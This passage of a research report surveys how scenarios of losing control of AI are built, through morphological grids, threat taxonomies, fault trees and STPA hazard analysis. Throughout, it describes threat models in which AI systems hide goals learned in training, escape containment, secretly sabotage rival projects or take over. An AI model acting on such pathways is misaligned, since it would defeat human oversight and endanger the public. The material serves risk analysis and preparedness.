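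| Future | Arrival of advanced AI | Setting | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | after about 2062 | low capability, decentralised, US or EU, nations turn inward | misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | about 2042 to 2062 | moderate capability, competitive take-off, multipolar, centred in the West | structural change faster than institutions can manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | about 2042 to 2062 | networks of interacting agents, West | misaligned goals and runaway distributed systems |
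| Emergence | before 2042 | fast take-off, centralised, East or South Asia, arms race | system failures, inner misalignment and power-seeking |

They say that these four futures "span the universe of plausible futures", but the procedure doesn't support this, because they never determined which full configurations were plausible. The claim also goes further than their description of the project as exploratory.

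The paper defines one of its futures, Shadow Intelligent Networks, inconsistently. It describes a low-capability network but bases it on the AI ecology value, which it defines as reaching human or superhuman ability. It also calls the technology widely distributed while making monopolisation a key feature. These descriptions could probably be reconciled, for instance by having a few companies own a network that reaches everywhere. A consistency check would have required this before the story was written.

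One strength of the study is its use of a survey, which can include people who would never attend the same workshop. The respondents' organisations included leading AI companies. The study also produced some combinations that aren't obvious. In Accelerating Change, for example, safety standards and governance do fairly well despite geopolitical rivalry, and progress comes from giving AI a physical or simulated body. But clustering by score tends to favour familiar stories. Emergence, for example, is close to the sudden takeover that writers on AI risk had described for years.

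### The ratings four years later

The survey's respondents rated how likely it was that AI would become able to do most of the cognitive tasks a person can within each of three time ranges. They gave 20 to 40 years a likelihood of 0.66, under 20 years 0.42, and over 40 years slightly more than 0.42.

These ratings look slow in late 2026. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), leading models in March 2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they succeeded as often on tasks that take people 12 hours. AI already surpasses experts in some domains. In three of the office's five scenarios, AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, though the office doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are. The Millennium Project (2026), which collects expert judgements about the future,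 wrote in August that people may face several AIs more capable than themselves within the next few years.

It is not yet known whether advanced AI will arrive within 20 years of the survey, so the respondents may still be right. But one value in the grid is already obsolete. Balancing Act's "low" capability value assumes that AI would stay at its 2022 level, and AI has since progressed far beyond that. Even the Government Office for Science's lowest capability score for 2030 describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

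The change in timelines also shows a gap in the four futures. Emergence is the only one in which advanced AI arrives within 20 years, and there it comes from a centralised programme in Asia. None of the four has it arriving that soon from several leading companies, with the first system in the US or Western Europe, though this is now an obvious case to plan for. The grid contains 559,872 configurations that fit this case, with the values "under 20 years", "multipolar" and "US and Western Europe".

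### Planning with a few strategic parameters

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research organisation, starts with far fewer variables. These are "strategic parameters", features of the world that affect which AI policies would work, such as how soon transformative AI arrives, how quickly it improves after that, and how hard it is to align. Convergence Analysis calls each combination of parameter values a scenario, with or without a narrative.

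One of its examples combines two existing sets of scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek considered three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5. The AI company Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining them gives a three-by-three grid, small enough for an analyst to test a policy against all nine scenarios.

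Reading scenarios in full helps an analyst notice when one parameter changes the significance of another. For example, on timelines alone, AGI in 20 years might seem better than AGI in 5 because it leaves more time to prepare. But if alignment turns out to be easy, earlier AGI could be better because people would get its benefits sooner.

Convergence Analysis puts the limit of such direct reasoning at about four to six parameters, or 81 to 729 scenarios if each parameter has three values. Its example of a study at the limit, Hua and Belfield's work on EU competition law, has four parameters with three values and one with six, which gives 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately, which kept the work manageable but missed most of the effects of combining parameters.

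The organisation also credits the survey by Kilian and colleagues with extracting a manageable number of scenarios from a large grid by separating plausible combinations of values from implausible ones. That is too generous, since low capability with fast take-off ranks above low capability with slow take-off in the averages. But the organisation is right in its main criticism, that the four futures describe clusters of expert forecasts and are only as useful for prediction as those forecasts.

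Another approach for large numbers of parameters is a model by Clarke and colleagues, which has 26. They drew a diagram of how the parameters influence each other, so the dependencies are explicit and anyone can dispute them. But the diagram takes a lot of work to get right, and a simple chain of causes may not capture an unprecedented event.

A grid of strategic parameters describes the conditions in which an AI system might escape human control, but not how it would happen. For example, "AGI in five years, alignment hard" doesn't specify which system escapes or why nobody stops it. Convergence Analysis uses threat models separately, as criteria for judging whether a strategy would prevent a catastrophe. Its grids are therefore more useful for choosing a policy than for finding pathways that nobody has described.

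### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

British officials used morphological analysis in 2023 to write an earlier set of scenarios ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used five dimensions: capability, access, safety, level of use and global cooperation. Taking the two extremes of each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office tested the extremes against each other and removed incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

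In this study, unlike in the Kilian study, people judged whether outcomes fitted together. Experts thought low global cooperation fitted best with less safe AI and with high capability, because an arms race could connect them. They didn't treat this as a strict rule, and in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" cooperation scores one out of five while safety scores five. This combination is unusual but possible, since a few companies could build safe products even if governments fail to cooperate.

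The vote left another gap, since none of the five scenarios scores above three for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. Experts had associated high cooperation with safer, more controlled and more widely used AI, and the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures because it wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers. This makes sense for testing policy, but the five scenarios don't cover how people might lose control of AI while governments cooperate well.

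The 2026 edition separates job losses from the general use of AI, which makes six dimensions. Each is scored from one to five, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles, of which the Government Office for Science wrote up five. The office describes eliminating incoherent combinations only for the 2023 set. The new edition keeps many of the old themes and adds one scenario to balance risks with opportunities.

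Active loss of control appears most clearly in "Take-Off", where AI systems hide goals they picked up in training and gain significant control over critical systems. "Transformation Economy" is closer to passive loss, because AI is generally safe but people are "out of the loop" for most tasks. The low end of the security scale combines AI that evades control with severe malicious use, which makes some other cases hard to express, such as a world that has stopped criminals from misusing AI but can't control the AI itself.

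The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it admits that high capability could coexist with low adoption. One such case matters for loss of control because a developer might keep a very capable system for internal use, where few outsiders would see it fail.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also combined morphological analysis with expert consultation in *Advanced AI*. Their five scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Like the British officials, they wanted the scenarios to be diverse as well as plausible. The Centre says it also gathered feedback through contact with other scenario projects, including one at Convergence Analysis. If two groups in such close contact produce similar scenarios, that is only weak evidence that they have covered the important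 possibilities.

### Filling cells with known scenarios

A grid can also be used to sample scenarios that other people have already written. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to find out what governments would need in an AI crisis. They chose four classes of threat, including loss of control, and gave each class three dimensions with two values each, making eight cells per class and 32 in total. They filled the cells with scenarios from published sources and, where several fitted a cell, chose the more severe.

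For loss of control, the dimensions are whether the AI is concentrated or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. The paper gives the library 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few cells apparently stayed empty. An empty cell is informative because it could mean that the combination makes no sense or that nobody has thought of it.

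In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had listed against the scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and don't put much weight on them.

Intent is a dimension in the other three classes but not in loss of control. The grid therefore doesn't require a scenario in which someone deliberately gives up control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several motives for doing so. The researchers also preferred scenarios with clear trigger events, which made slow, passive loss of control less likely to be included. They acknowledge that their choice of classes and dimensions determines what the method can find, and that another team would have chosen differently.

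Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, started with six well-known risks and described each along seven dimensions. Six dimensions have two values: intentional or not, competent or incompetent, one agent or several, linear or non-linear, harm confined to those involved or spilling over to others, and first-order or second-order effects. The seventh, the entity responsible, can be humans, AI or both. This gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations, though Chin doesn't work through them.

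Two of the six risks are sudden loss of control, in which a single competent AI acts along a linear path, and gradual loss of control, which involves several agents and a non-linear process. Chin marks a dimension "variable" where it isn't specifically relevant to a risk. If a variable dimension can take any value, the six risks cover 31 of the 192 combinations according to the summary table, or 40 according to the main text, which describes gradual loss more loosely. That leaves at least 152 combinations with no assigned risk.

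One of the unassigned combinations is an unintentional error by a single incompetent AI that directly harms the people involved, as when the coding agent deleted a company's database. Chin considered only catastrophes and calls the six risks non-exhaustive, so omitting that incident isn't a mistake. But someone looking for new scenarios could start by imagining a catastrophic version of each unassigned combination. For this one, it might be an agent that mistakenly disables a power grid's safety controls and can't restore them.

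The dimensions also don't distinguish between some of the risks that Chin does include. An intentional, sudden takeover by an AI has the same values on all seven dimensions as a cyberattack by an AI. To distinguish such risks, Chin draws a separate flowchart for each one, showing the steps from the initial hazard to the harm.

Developers now also use small grids to generate training or test cases. *SIGMA* (2026), for example, combines 12 domains, such as education and AI research, with three threat models to guide a scenario generator through 36 combinations. The grid doesn't require equal numbers of scenarios from each combination, so the generator can cover all 36 and still explore some of them only superficially.

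Most of these grids still don't show whether events could lead to a given combination. *Polyscene* (2026), which concerns automated scenario planning in general, adds such a test. Its software counts a combination as an outcome only if a plan can reach it within a set budget, and every state along the way must meet the consistency constraints. An analyst using a similar rule for loss of control would have to show how a leaked model gets from one computer to thousands before keeping the combination of "leaked copy" and "many copies". The result would still depend on which actions the analyst allowed the planner to use.

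## Taxonomies of AI threats and their claims to be exhaustive

An analyst using a morphological grid lists all the combinations and then looks for the ones that make sense. A taxonomist starts with the whole set of cases, such as every catastrophe involving AI, and divides it into named classes. Some taxonomists claim that their classes are exhaustive, meaning that every case must fall into one of them, including cases nobody has thought of. A taxonomy can be exhaustive and still be of very little use to a planner.

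### Trees of yes-or-no questions

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society with five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The analyst asks them in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Class if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
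| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5, criminal weaponisation |

A case with five "yes" answers is Type 6, state weaponisation. In one of the paper's stories, a social media company generates a large amount of artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the text leaks onto the internet. A single company made it, so the first answer is yes. The company didn't expect the text to affect society at large, so the second answer is no and the case is Type 2.

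Every case gets exactly one type in this tree. The first question answered "no" determines the type, so a case with "yes" to the first two questions and "no" to the third is Type 3. A case with "yes" to all five questions is Type 6.

The tree achieves this by discarding detail. Asking all five questions about every case would give 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. Stopping at the first "no" puts 16 of them into Type 1, eight into Type 2, four into Type 3, two into Type 4 and one each into Types 5 and 6. Not all 32 make sense, since a scattered crowd of creators has no single intention, but stopping early still produces some odd groupings. A leak from a government laboratory and a leak from a start-up are both Type 2, because the analyst stops before reaching the question about states.

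The proof also assumes that every question has a clear answer. If half of a company's engineers expect a disaster and the other half expect a harmless product, it's unclear what "the creators" expect. Because the questions concern creators, a terrorist who misuses an ordinary chatbot doesn't fit criminal weaponisation. Read literally, the tree puts this case in Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the chatbot's developer expected. The same is true of an AI system that deceives its developer and escapes, so active loss of control has no class of its own.

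In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman consider only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They class an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise by whether states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself held the intent. An event that fits several of these five classes goes into the earliest one on the list.

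They call the five classes exhaustive. The division between intentional and unintentional is exhaustive because one is the negation of the other. The division by who held the intent is only a list, so it is complete only if no one and nothing else could hold an intent. A leaderless movement of millions is neither a state nor an institution, and it is much larger than the small group in their scenario for individuals. An analyst could stretch "individuals" to include it, but that would be a choice of definition rather than a logical necessity.

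Even the first division can be hard to apply. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Growing food becomes less profitable than covering farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. The machines also kill violent protesters as pests. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if someone meant to kill only part of the population, as long as almost everyone died as a result, so this story counts as unintentional only because starvation causes most of the deaths. In their story of intentional omnicide by AI, the systems harvest living things, including people, as material and fuel. The two stories are hard to tell apart because in both, machines kill people while pursuing something else.

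### Complete classes without mechanisms

An exhaustive division of risks can be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which puts every risk into one of two classes.

A more sensible division can have the same weakness. Chin recounts how a 1974 paper proposed that chemicals common in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer. Someone in 1970 could have exhaustively divided environmental damage into deliberate and accidental. Ozone loss would have belonged under "accidental", but nobody reading the division would have thought to investigate refrigerators.

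Critch and Tsimerman define "unintentional" omnicide by the absence of an intent to kill, which makes it in effect a residual class. It includes their story about farmland and every fatal accident that no one has imagined. Dividing the class further doesn't remove the problem. If an analyst splits it into "by starvation" and "not by starvation", the second group still includes every unimagined accident that doesn't involve starvation.

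Logic shows only that a case could fall into such a class. To describe one, someone has to know or guess how events could unfold. Both taxonomies do this through made-up stories, so the scenarios still come from imagination even though the classes are systematic. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive, and say a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

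### Crossed variables

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause can be someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. The two timings and four causes combine into eight categories, and Yampolskiy found examples for all of them.

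Some of Yampolskiy's examples probably exist only to fill a cell in the grid. For AI that becomes dangerous because of its environment before deployment, he suggests a system that people decode from an extraterrestrial signal. For environmental causes after deployment, he suggests a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping a system friendly. A grid is supposed to produce such examples, since it makes the analyst consider possibilities that would otherwise get no attention. But the cells differ greatly in importance, and Yampolskiy considers AI that someone makes dangerous on purpose the most serious problem.

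Later researchers disagreed about how complete the grid is. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used it as the starting point for a causal taxonomy because it was widely cited, simple and comprehensive, and its definitions were clear enough. Critch and Russell call it non-exhaustive because it rests on the assumption that a system's creators share one intention, whereas harm can come from several systems that different people built for different purposes. Yampolskiy mentions that AIs which are safe individually may be dangerous as a group, but he has to put this under systems that become dangerous independently after deployment. It fits poorly there because no single system has changed.

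He concedes that a system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment, and that the distinction becomes very blurry for AI that improves itself. Most of the problems he lists could fit in more than one cell, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. That works for a survey, but it means the number of examples in each cell partly reflects his judgement.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* has a much larger table. Its eight rows are levels of AI, from current narrow systems to one that spans the galaxy. Its ten columns show where agency lies in the catastrophe, including human error, terrorism, a misaligned AI and the interaction of many agents. About two-thirds of the 80 cells are empty. The table gives only typical examples, so an empty cell doesn't mean the combination is impossible.

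Turchin and Denkenberger say their classification identified neglected risks, such as bioterrorists using narrow AI, or an AI that takes over the world and much later stops working. They want taxonomies to be exhaustive because comparing hypotheses requires the full range of them. But they think their own list probably lacks some of the most serious scenarios. They also deliberately left out some dangers of narrow AI to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

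Three of the table's eight rows are stages in an escape, in which an AI turns against its creators, stays confined for a while and then hides on the internet. The table therefore covers an escape in detail, but a slow loss of control has to fit into rows defined only by how capable the AI is.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how failures combine to cause a disaster. Engineers start with the disaster, which they call the top event, and work down to its causes. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events directly below it happen. An OR gate means that any one of the events directly below it is enough.

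Suppose the top event is that criminals run a stolen AI model. They need to obtain the model file AND have computers powerful enough to run it. They obtain the file if an employee copies it OR a hacker breaks in. The tree yields two scenarios, one with the employee and one with the hacker, and both require the computers. Engineers call each scenario a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one of them were removed. Security analysts draw attack trees in much the same way, with the attacker's goal at the top.

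Barrett and Baum applied this method to AI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, considered an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people in every respect, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions:

- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
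- People build a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

If any of the six conditions is false, this catastrophe can't happen, so each is also a place to intervene. Further down, the tree divides some conditions into alternatives. It gives seven routes to a seed AI, for example, including copying a whole human brain. This route has its own AND gate, because developers must scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the result as a simulation.

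The choice of gate can change the number of scenarios considerably, as the containment condition shows. Barrett and Baum describe six ways for limits on self-improvement to fail: a fast or slow takeoff, each through more hardware, better hardware or better software. They describe two ways for containment of the finished superintelligence to fail: the developers may not have built any, or the AI may escape from it. They first write that containment as a whole fails if the limits fail "or" the superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this with "and". The restatement must be correct, because a superintelligence gets free only if it exists and is not contained. AND gives 6 × 2 = 12 combinations, whereas OR would give 6 + 2 = 8. Multiplying by the seven routes to a seed AI gives 84 or 56 combinations, before counting the ways to get its goals wrong.

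In two places, Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate was right and marked it "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into the seed AI. If the gate is AND, built-in safety fails only when all four measures fail, so one good measure would be enough. If it is OR, built-in safety fails when any one of them fails, so developers have to get all four right. Few written scenarios show this kind of uncertainty so clearly.

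The tree also has many residual classes. Three of the seven routes to a seed AI are "other" nodes, and more such nodes cover other attempts at safe goals, other types of failure and other safety measures. These make the OR gates exhaustive in the same way that "unintentional" completes Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy. But the residual classes can't widen the top event, because Barrett and Baum chose to cover only self-improving superintelligence. They also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to one is not in itself a catastrophe. The tree leaves out a society that depends on ordinary AI and can't turn it off.

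Critch and Russell compare their tree to a fault tree because in both, the branches at each point must cover every possibility. The logic is the same, but an engineer's fault tree usually branches on whether some part of a machine works, so each branch ends at something that can break. The tree in *TASRA* mostly branches on what people expected or intended, which helps assign responsibility but doesn't identify the part that failed.

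A 1975 US study was the first to use fault trees on a large scale, to assess the safety of nuclear reactors, whose parts engineers can name. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds fault trees much harder to apply to the most capable AI systems, because the method assumes that analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose systems in open-ended settings keep failing in new ways. In experiments, people also often failed to notice that a fault tree lacked major causes.

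### One chain or several routes

A scenario can look unlikely when it depends on many conditions that must all hold. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims that must all be true. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true, and multiplied them to get about 5 per cent by 2070. Modest doubt about each claim is enough to produce such a low figure, since six claims each with a probability of 61 per cent would multiply to about 5 per cent.

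The review calls this figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six assumptions is false. Carlsmith added a couple of percentage points to allow for this. The extra points are in effect the probability of a residual class, though nobody can say much about what that class contains.

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argued that writers should stop concentrating on a single scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Focusing on one scenario makes people miss others, and critics can fairly object that it needs many specific details to come true. Sotala looked instead for alternative routes, any one of which could lead to a catastrophe. Each additional route raises the overall probability of catastrophe. If there were four independent routes with a 5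 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

Sotala describes the alternatives with five variables:

- how much strategic advantage the AI has, "decisive" if it could dominate the world and "major" if it could cause at least ten million deaths;
- how capable it must be before it stops cooperating with people;
- where its capability comes from, such as rapid self-improvement, skill at cyberwarfare or a gradual shift in power;
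- how it gains autonomy, by escaping, by being released, or by giving advice that nobody dares to ignore;
- whether there is one AI or several.

If we count the most detailed options and treat the level at which cooperation ends as either low or high, this gives 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. Sotala writes out four. In one of them, Google follows an AI adviser's strategy until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while the adviser secretly sabotages rival AI projects. The AI never escapes, so an analyst who thinks only about escapes would miss this scenario.

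These variables form a morphological grid without a consistency check, so some of the 648 combinations are probably incoherent. One of the sources of capability is "something else", and Sotala says there may be dangerous combinations of abilities nobody knows about yet.

### Classes from the literature

Some authors build a taxonomy by sorting what other people have written. This keeps the classes close to arguments that people have made, but the taxonomy can contain only what someone has published and they have found in their search.

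*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) began with 1,781 documents from three academic databases, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. They used these to identify 13 categories of risk, such as control, democracy, the economy and warfare, and 50 sources of risk, such as automation bias and development races. The taxonomy describes what academics have written without judging whether any of it is plausible.

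The researchers searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", so a paper that used only the terms "takeover" or "loss of control" would not have matched. They included only work in English and excluded blogs and websites because they didn't find them useful. But much of the thinking about loss of control appears on blogs. *Threat Model Literature Review*, for example, is a blog post that contains the first public account of one of the threat models it covers. The researchers acknowledge that they used few databases and chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured reading of the literature.

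Stix and colleagues used different filters to choose the 12 scenarios they plotted. They searched mainly works about the implications of future AI progress, and kept only scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control and had an outcome whose cost they could estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in damage to critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. Stix and colleagues warn that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is easier to calculate.

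They plot severity against persistence but use the same cost estimate for both, arguing that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph shows only one variable. This matters for loss of control because a threat can be persistent without being severe. For example, a program might copy itself across the internet and resist every attempt to remove it, yet do almost no damage. This method cannot plot such a program as high in persistence and low in severity.

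On their logarithmic scale, where 100 stands for $550 trillion, the threshold for a national-level event is 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, is at about 71. They infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to incidents as small as today's. The scores are weak evidence of what the term means, because they searched works about the future and kept only scenarios whose outcomes they could put a dollar figure on. That method was unlikely to find many small incidents such as deleted databases.

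Chin's six risks also come from the literature. Three are the ones leading developers usually test for. Chin added the other three, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, because each has a distinct combination of values on Chin's dimensions and more people now consider them credible. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

Chin's seven dimensions don't include speed, although the names "sudden" and "gradual" loss of control refer to it. Chin instead separates the two risks by the number of agents and the linearity of the pathway. This leads to a strange precedent for gradual loss, the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion in value and prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. Chin counts the crash as gradual because the algorithms had taken years to become established. That fairly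 describes how the danger built up, but a regulator would need very different plans for a slow decline and for a crash that lasts minutes.

Researchers can measure how much taxonomies of AI threats overlap, but taxonomies that draw on the same publications will tend to include and omit the same threats.

### What each scheme can and cannot describe

The table lists the variables each scheme uses to define its classes, and some it leaves out that would matter for loss of control. An author may still discuss an omitted variable in the text or in a story.

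| Scheme | Variables it uses | Some variables it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | whether the creators are unified, what impact and risk they expect, whether they intend harm, whether they are state actors | the AI's own aims, users' intentions, speed, chance of recovery |
| Critch and Tsimerman | whether there was an intent to kill, who held it | outcomes that kill few people, falling birth rates, speed, cause of death |
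| Yampolskiy | when the AI became dangerous, what made it so | severity, speed, interaction between developers with different aims |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | level of AI, location of agency | place of deployment, whether anyone notices, chance of recovery |
| Barrett and Baum | type of seed AI, takeoff, containment, safety of goals, deterrence | dependence on ordinary AI, harm without superintelligence |
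| Sotala | strategic advantage, threshold for turning on people, source of capability, route to autonomy, number of AIs | why the AI's goals conflict with people's, whether anyone notices |
| Stix and colleagues | severity and persistence, both estimated from cost | cause, intent, speed, loss of power without measurable damage |
| Chin | intent, competence, entity responsible, number of agents, linearity, reach, order of effects | speed, place of deployment, chance of recovery |
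| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | 13 subject areas, 50 sources of risk | severity, likelihood, order of events |

An emergency planner would want a taxonomy to cover speed, how hard it would be to stop the harm, and whether people notice the problem in time and decide to act. Of the nine taxonomies, only Barrett and Baum's gives speed its own branch, only Stix and colleagues' grades how hard the harm would be to stop, and none has a variable for whether people notice and act.

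### A slow loss of control in nine schemes

Suppose that over fifteen years, companies hand their purchasing, hiring and planning to AI systems from many developers. Every system does what its owner asks. Firms that keep people in charge can't compete, and they close. Nobody has died, but the government eventually finds that it can't switch the systems off without halting food deliveries.

Four of the schemes have an obvious place for this case. Critch and Russell would call it Type 1, and their story of a "production web" of automated companies begins similarly, though it ends with the companies using up resources that people need to survive. Chin would call it gradual loss of control. Turchin and Denkenberger include an "ascending non-human economy", which they class with the risks from fairly limited AI systems and attribute to many agents interacting. The case also resembles Sotala's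 "gradual takeover", in which companies and governments release many AIs for economic reasons, but Sotala's variables include a point at which an AI stops cooperating, and the systems in this case never stop cooperating.

Small differences in the case can change its type. If one company had supplied all the systems, the case would no longer be Type 1. To classify it, Critch and Russell would need to know what that company expected, even though the consequences for the public would be identical.

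It's much harder to place the case in Yampolskiy's grid, because no particular AI has become dangerous. An analyst could argue that it was a mistake after deployment, or that the systems became dangerous independently. In the systemic-risk taxonomy, the case belongs under the economy, power and irreversible change, so anyone who counted entries might record it as three risks. It probably doesn't belong under "control", which the researchers define as AI acting against human interests because of misalignment, loss of control or a rogue system.

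The other three schemes exclude it. Critch and Tsimerman would classify the case only once almost everyone was dead, as an unintentional omnicide. Barrett and Baum's tree requires a self-improving AI, which this case lacks. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment, although they also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. All of them state these limits, but readers could still mistake one of their lists for a complete list of the ways to lose control.

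### When a coarse scheme is enough

A scheme with a few broad classes can still support equally broad decisions. Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability because this bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. For Type 1 harms, they recommend an institution that monitors how computing systems interact around the world, since no single company could be responsible for the harm or even notice it. A government could set up such an institution without knowing whether the harm will start in finance, agriculture or freight.

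The class also led them to a story that the usual picture of one misaligned system would not have suggested. It made them ask what happens when no unified group is accountable, and the production web was one of their answers. This is the best evidence that an exhaustive tree can help people find scenarios, although the tree only raised the question and they came up with the story themselves.

Broad classes also make it easy to see where plans are missing. Critch and Tsimerman say that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide, which they admit is a tautology. But a government that had prepared only for an AI that intends to kill could use their list to see that it had no plans for the other four. Critch and Tsimerman expect each kind to need different preventive measures.

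The classes are less helpful to an engineer who has to decide what to monitor, because "unintentional" doesn't correspond to any measurement. Barrett and Baum's tree covers far fewer of the ways people could lose control, but it is more useful here because an entry like "the AI escapes containment" at least suggests watching the network connections.

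## Deriving scenarios from a model of who controls what

Engineers who draw a fault tree look for parts that can fail, but an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the resulting vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer, which shut down the engines, as its designers had specified for a landing. The lander was still in the air and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. NASA's safety assessment had relied on fault trees and another method that looks for failures. It missed that the software needed a rule to keep the engines running unless a landing signal was active.

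Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that can find such cases. Analysts start with a diagram of who controls what, and look for ways in which that control could be inadequate. "Control" here includes a computer's command to an engine, a manager's instruction and a regulator's rule. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to using it on real projects. Barrett and colleagues chose STPA for their study of AI mainly because it already treats safety problems as losses of control.

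### From losses to loss scenarios

An STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts decide where the system ends, then list the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For a company whose AI agent maintains its software, one loss might be that customers' records disappear, and one hazard might be that the agent can delete records without anyone checking. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not delete records unchecked. The analysts can list loss of control itself as a loss or as a hazard, depending on whether they consider it a harm or only a danger.

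Next, they draw the control structure. Each controller is a person, a team or a program. Arrows down from a controller show its commands to whatever it controls, and arrows up to it show the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls. In the lander's process model, for example, the probe was already on the ground.

In the third step, the analysts go through the commands, which they call control actions, and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe. If the company's safety team can stop the agent, the results might look like this:

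| Type | Example for the command "stop the agent" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is deleting records and nobody stops it |
| Wrongly given | The team stops an agent that is working properly, halfway through a repair |
| Badly timed | The team stops the agent after the records have gone |
| Wrong duration | The team lets the agent restart before anyone has found the cause |

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The late stop might happen because the engineer who noticed the deletions had to wait for a director's approval. STPA users call such an explanation a loss scenario. Unlike a morphological configuration, it includes an order of events. A controller receives feedback, decides what to do and issues a command, and the system responds, so the analysts can locate the problem at a particular point in the loop.

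### Commands, contexts and guide words

The third step also uses a grid, with control actions down the side and the four types across the top. It grows slowly, because a new control action adds only four cells, whereas a new dimension in a morphological table multiplies the number of configurations. The four types cover nearly every case. A command is either given or not given, and the last two types separate out errors of timing and duration that analysts might otherwise overlook. But the list of control actions may be incomplete. If the diagram leaves out a controller, every scenario involving that controller's commands will be missing.

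Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, and contexts can also be laid out in a grid. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* uses the example of a train door controller whose process model has five variables. Four have three values each: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether someone is in the doorway and whether there is an emergency. The fifth, the position of the door, has four values. That makes 3⁴ × 4 = 324 contexts. Judging whether it would be dangerous to give or withhold each of the controller's four commands in every context would take 2,592 decisions. Many of these are easy to combine. For example, opening the doors of a moving train is dangerous whether or not someone is in the doorway.

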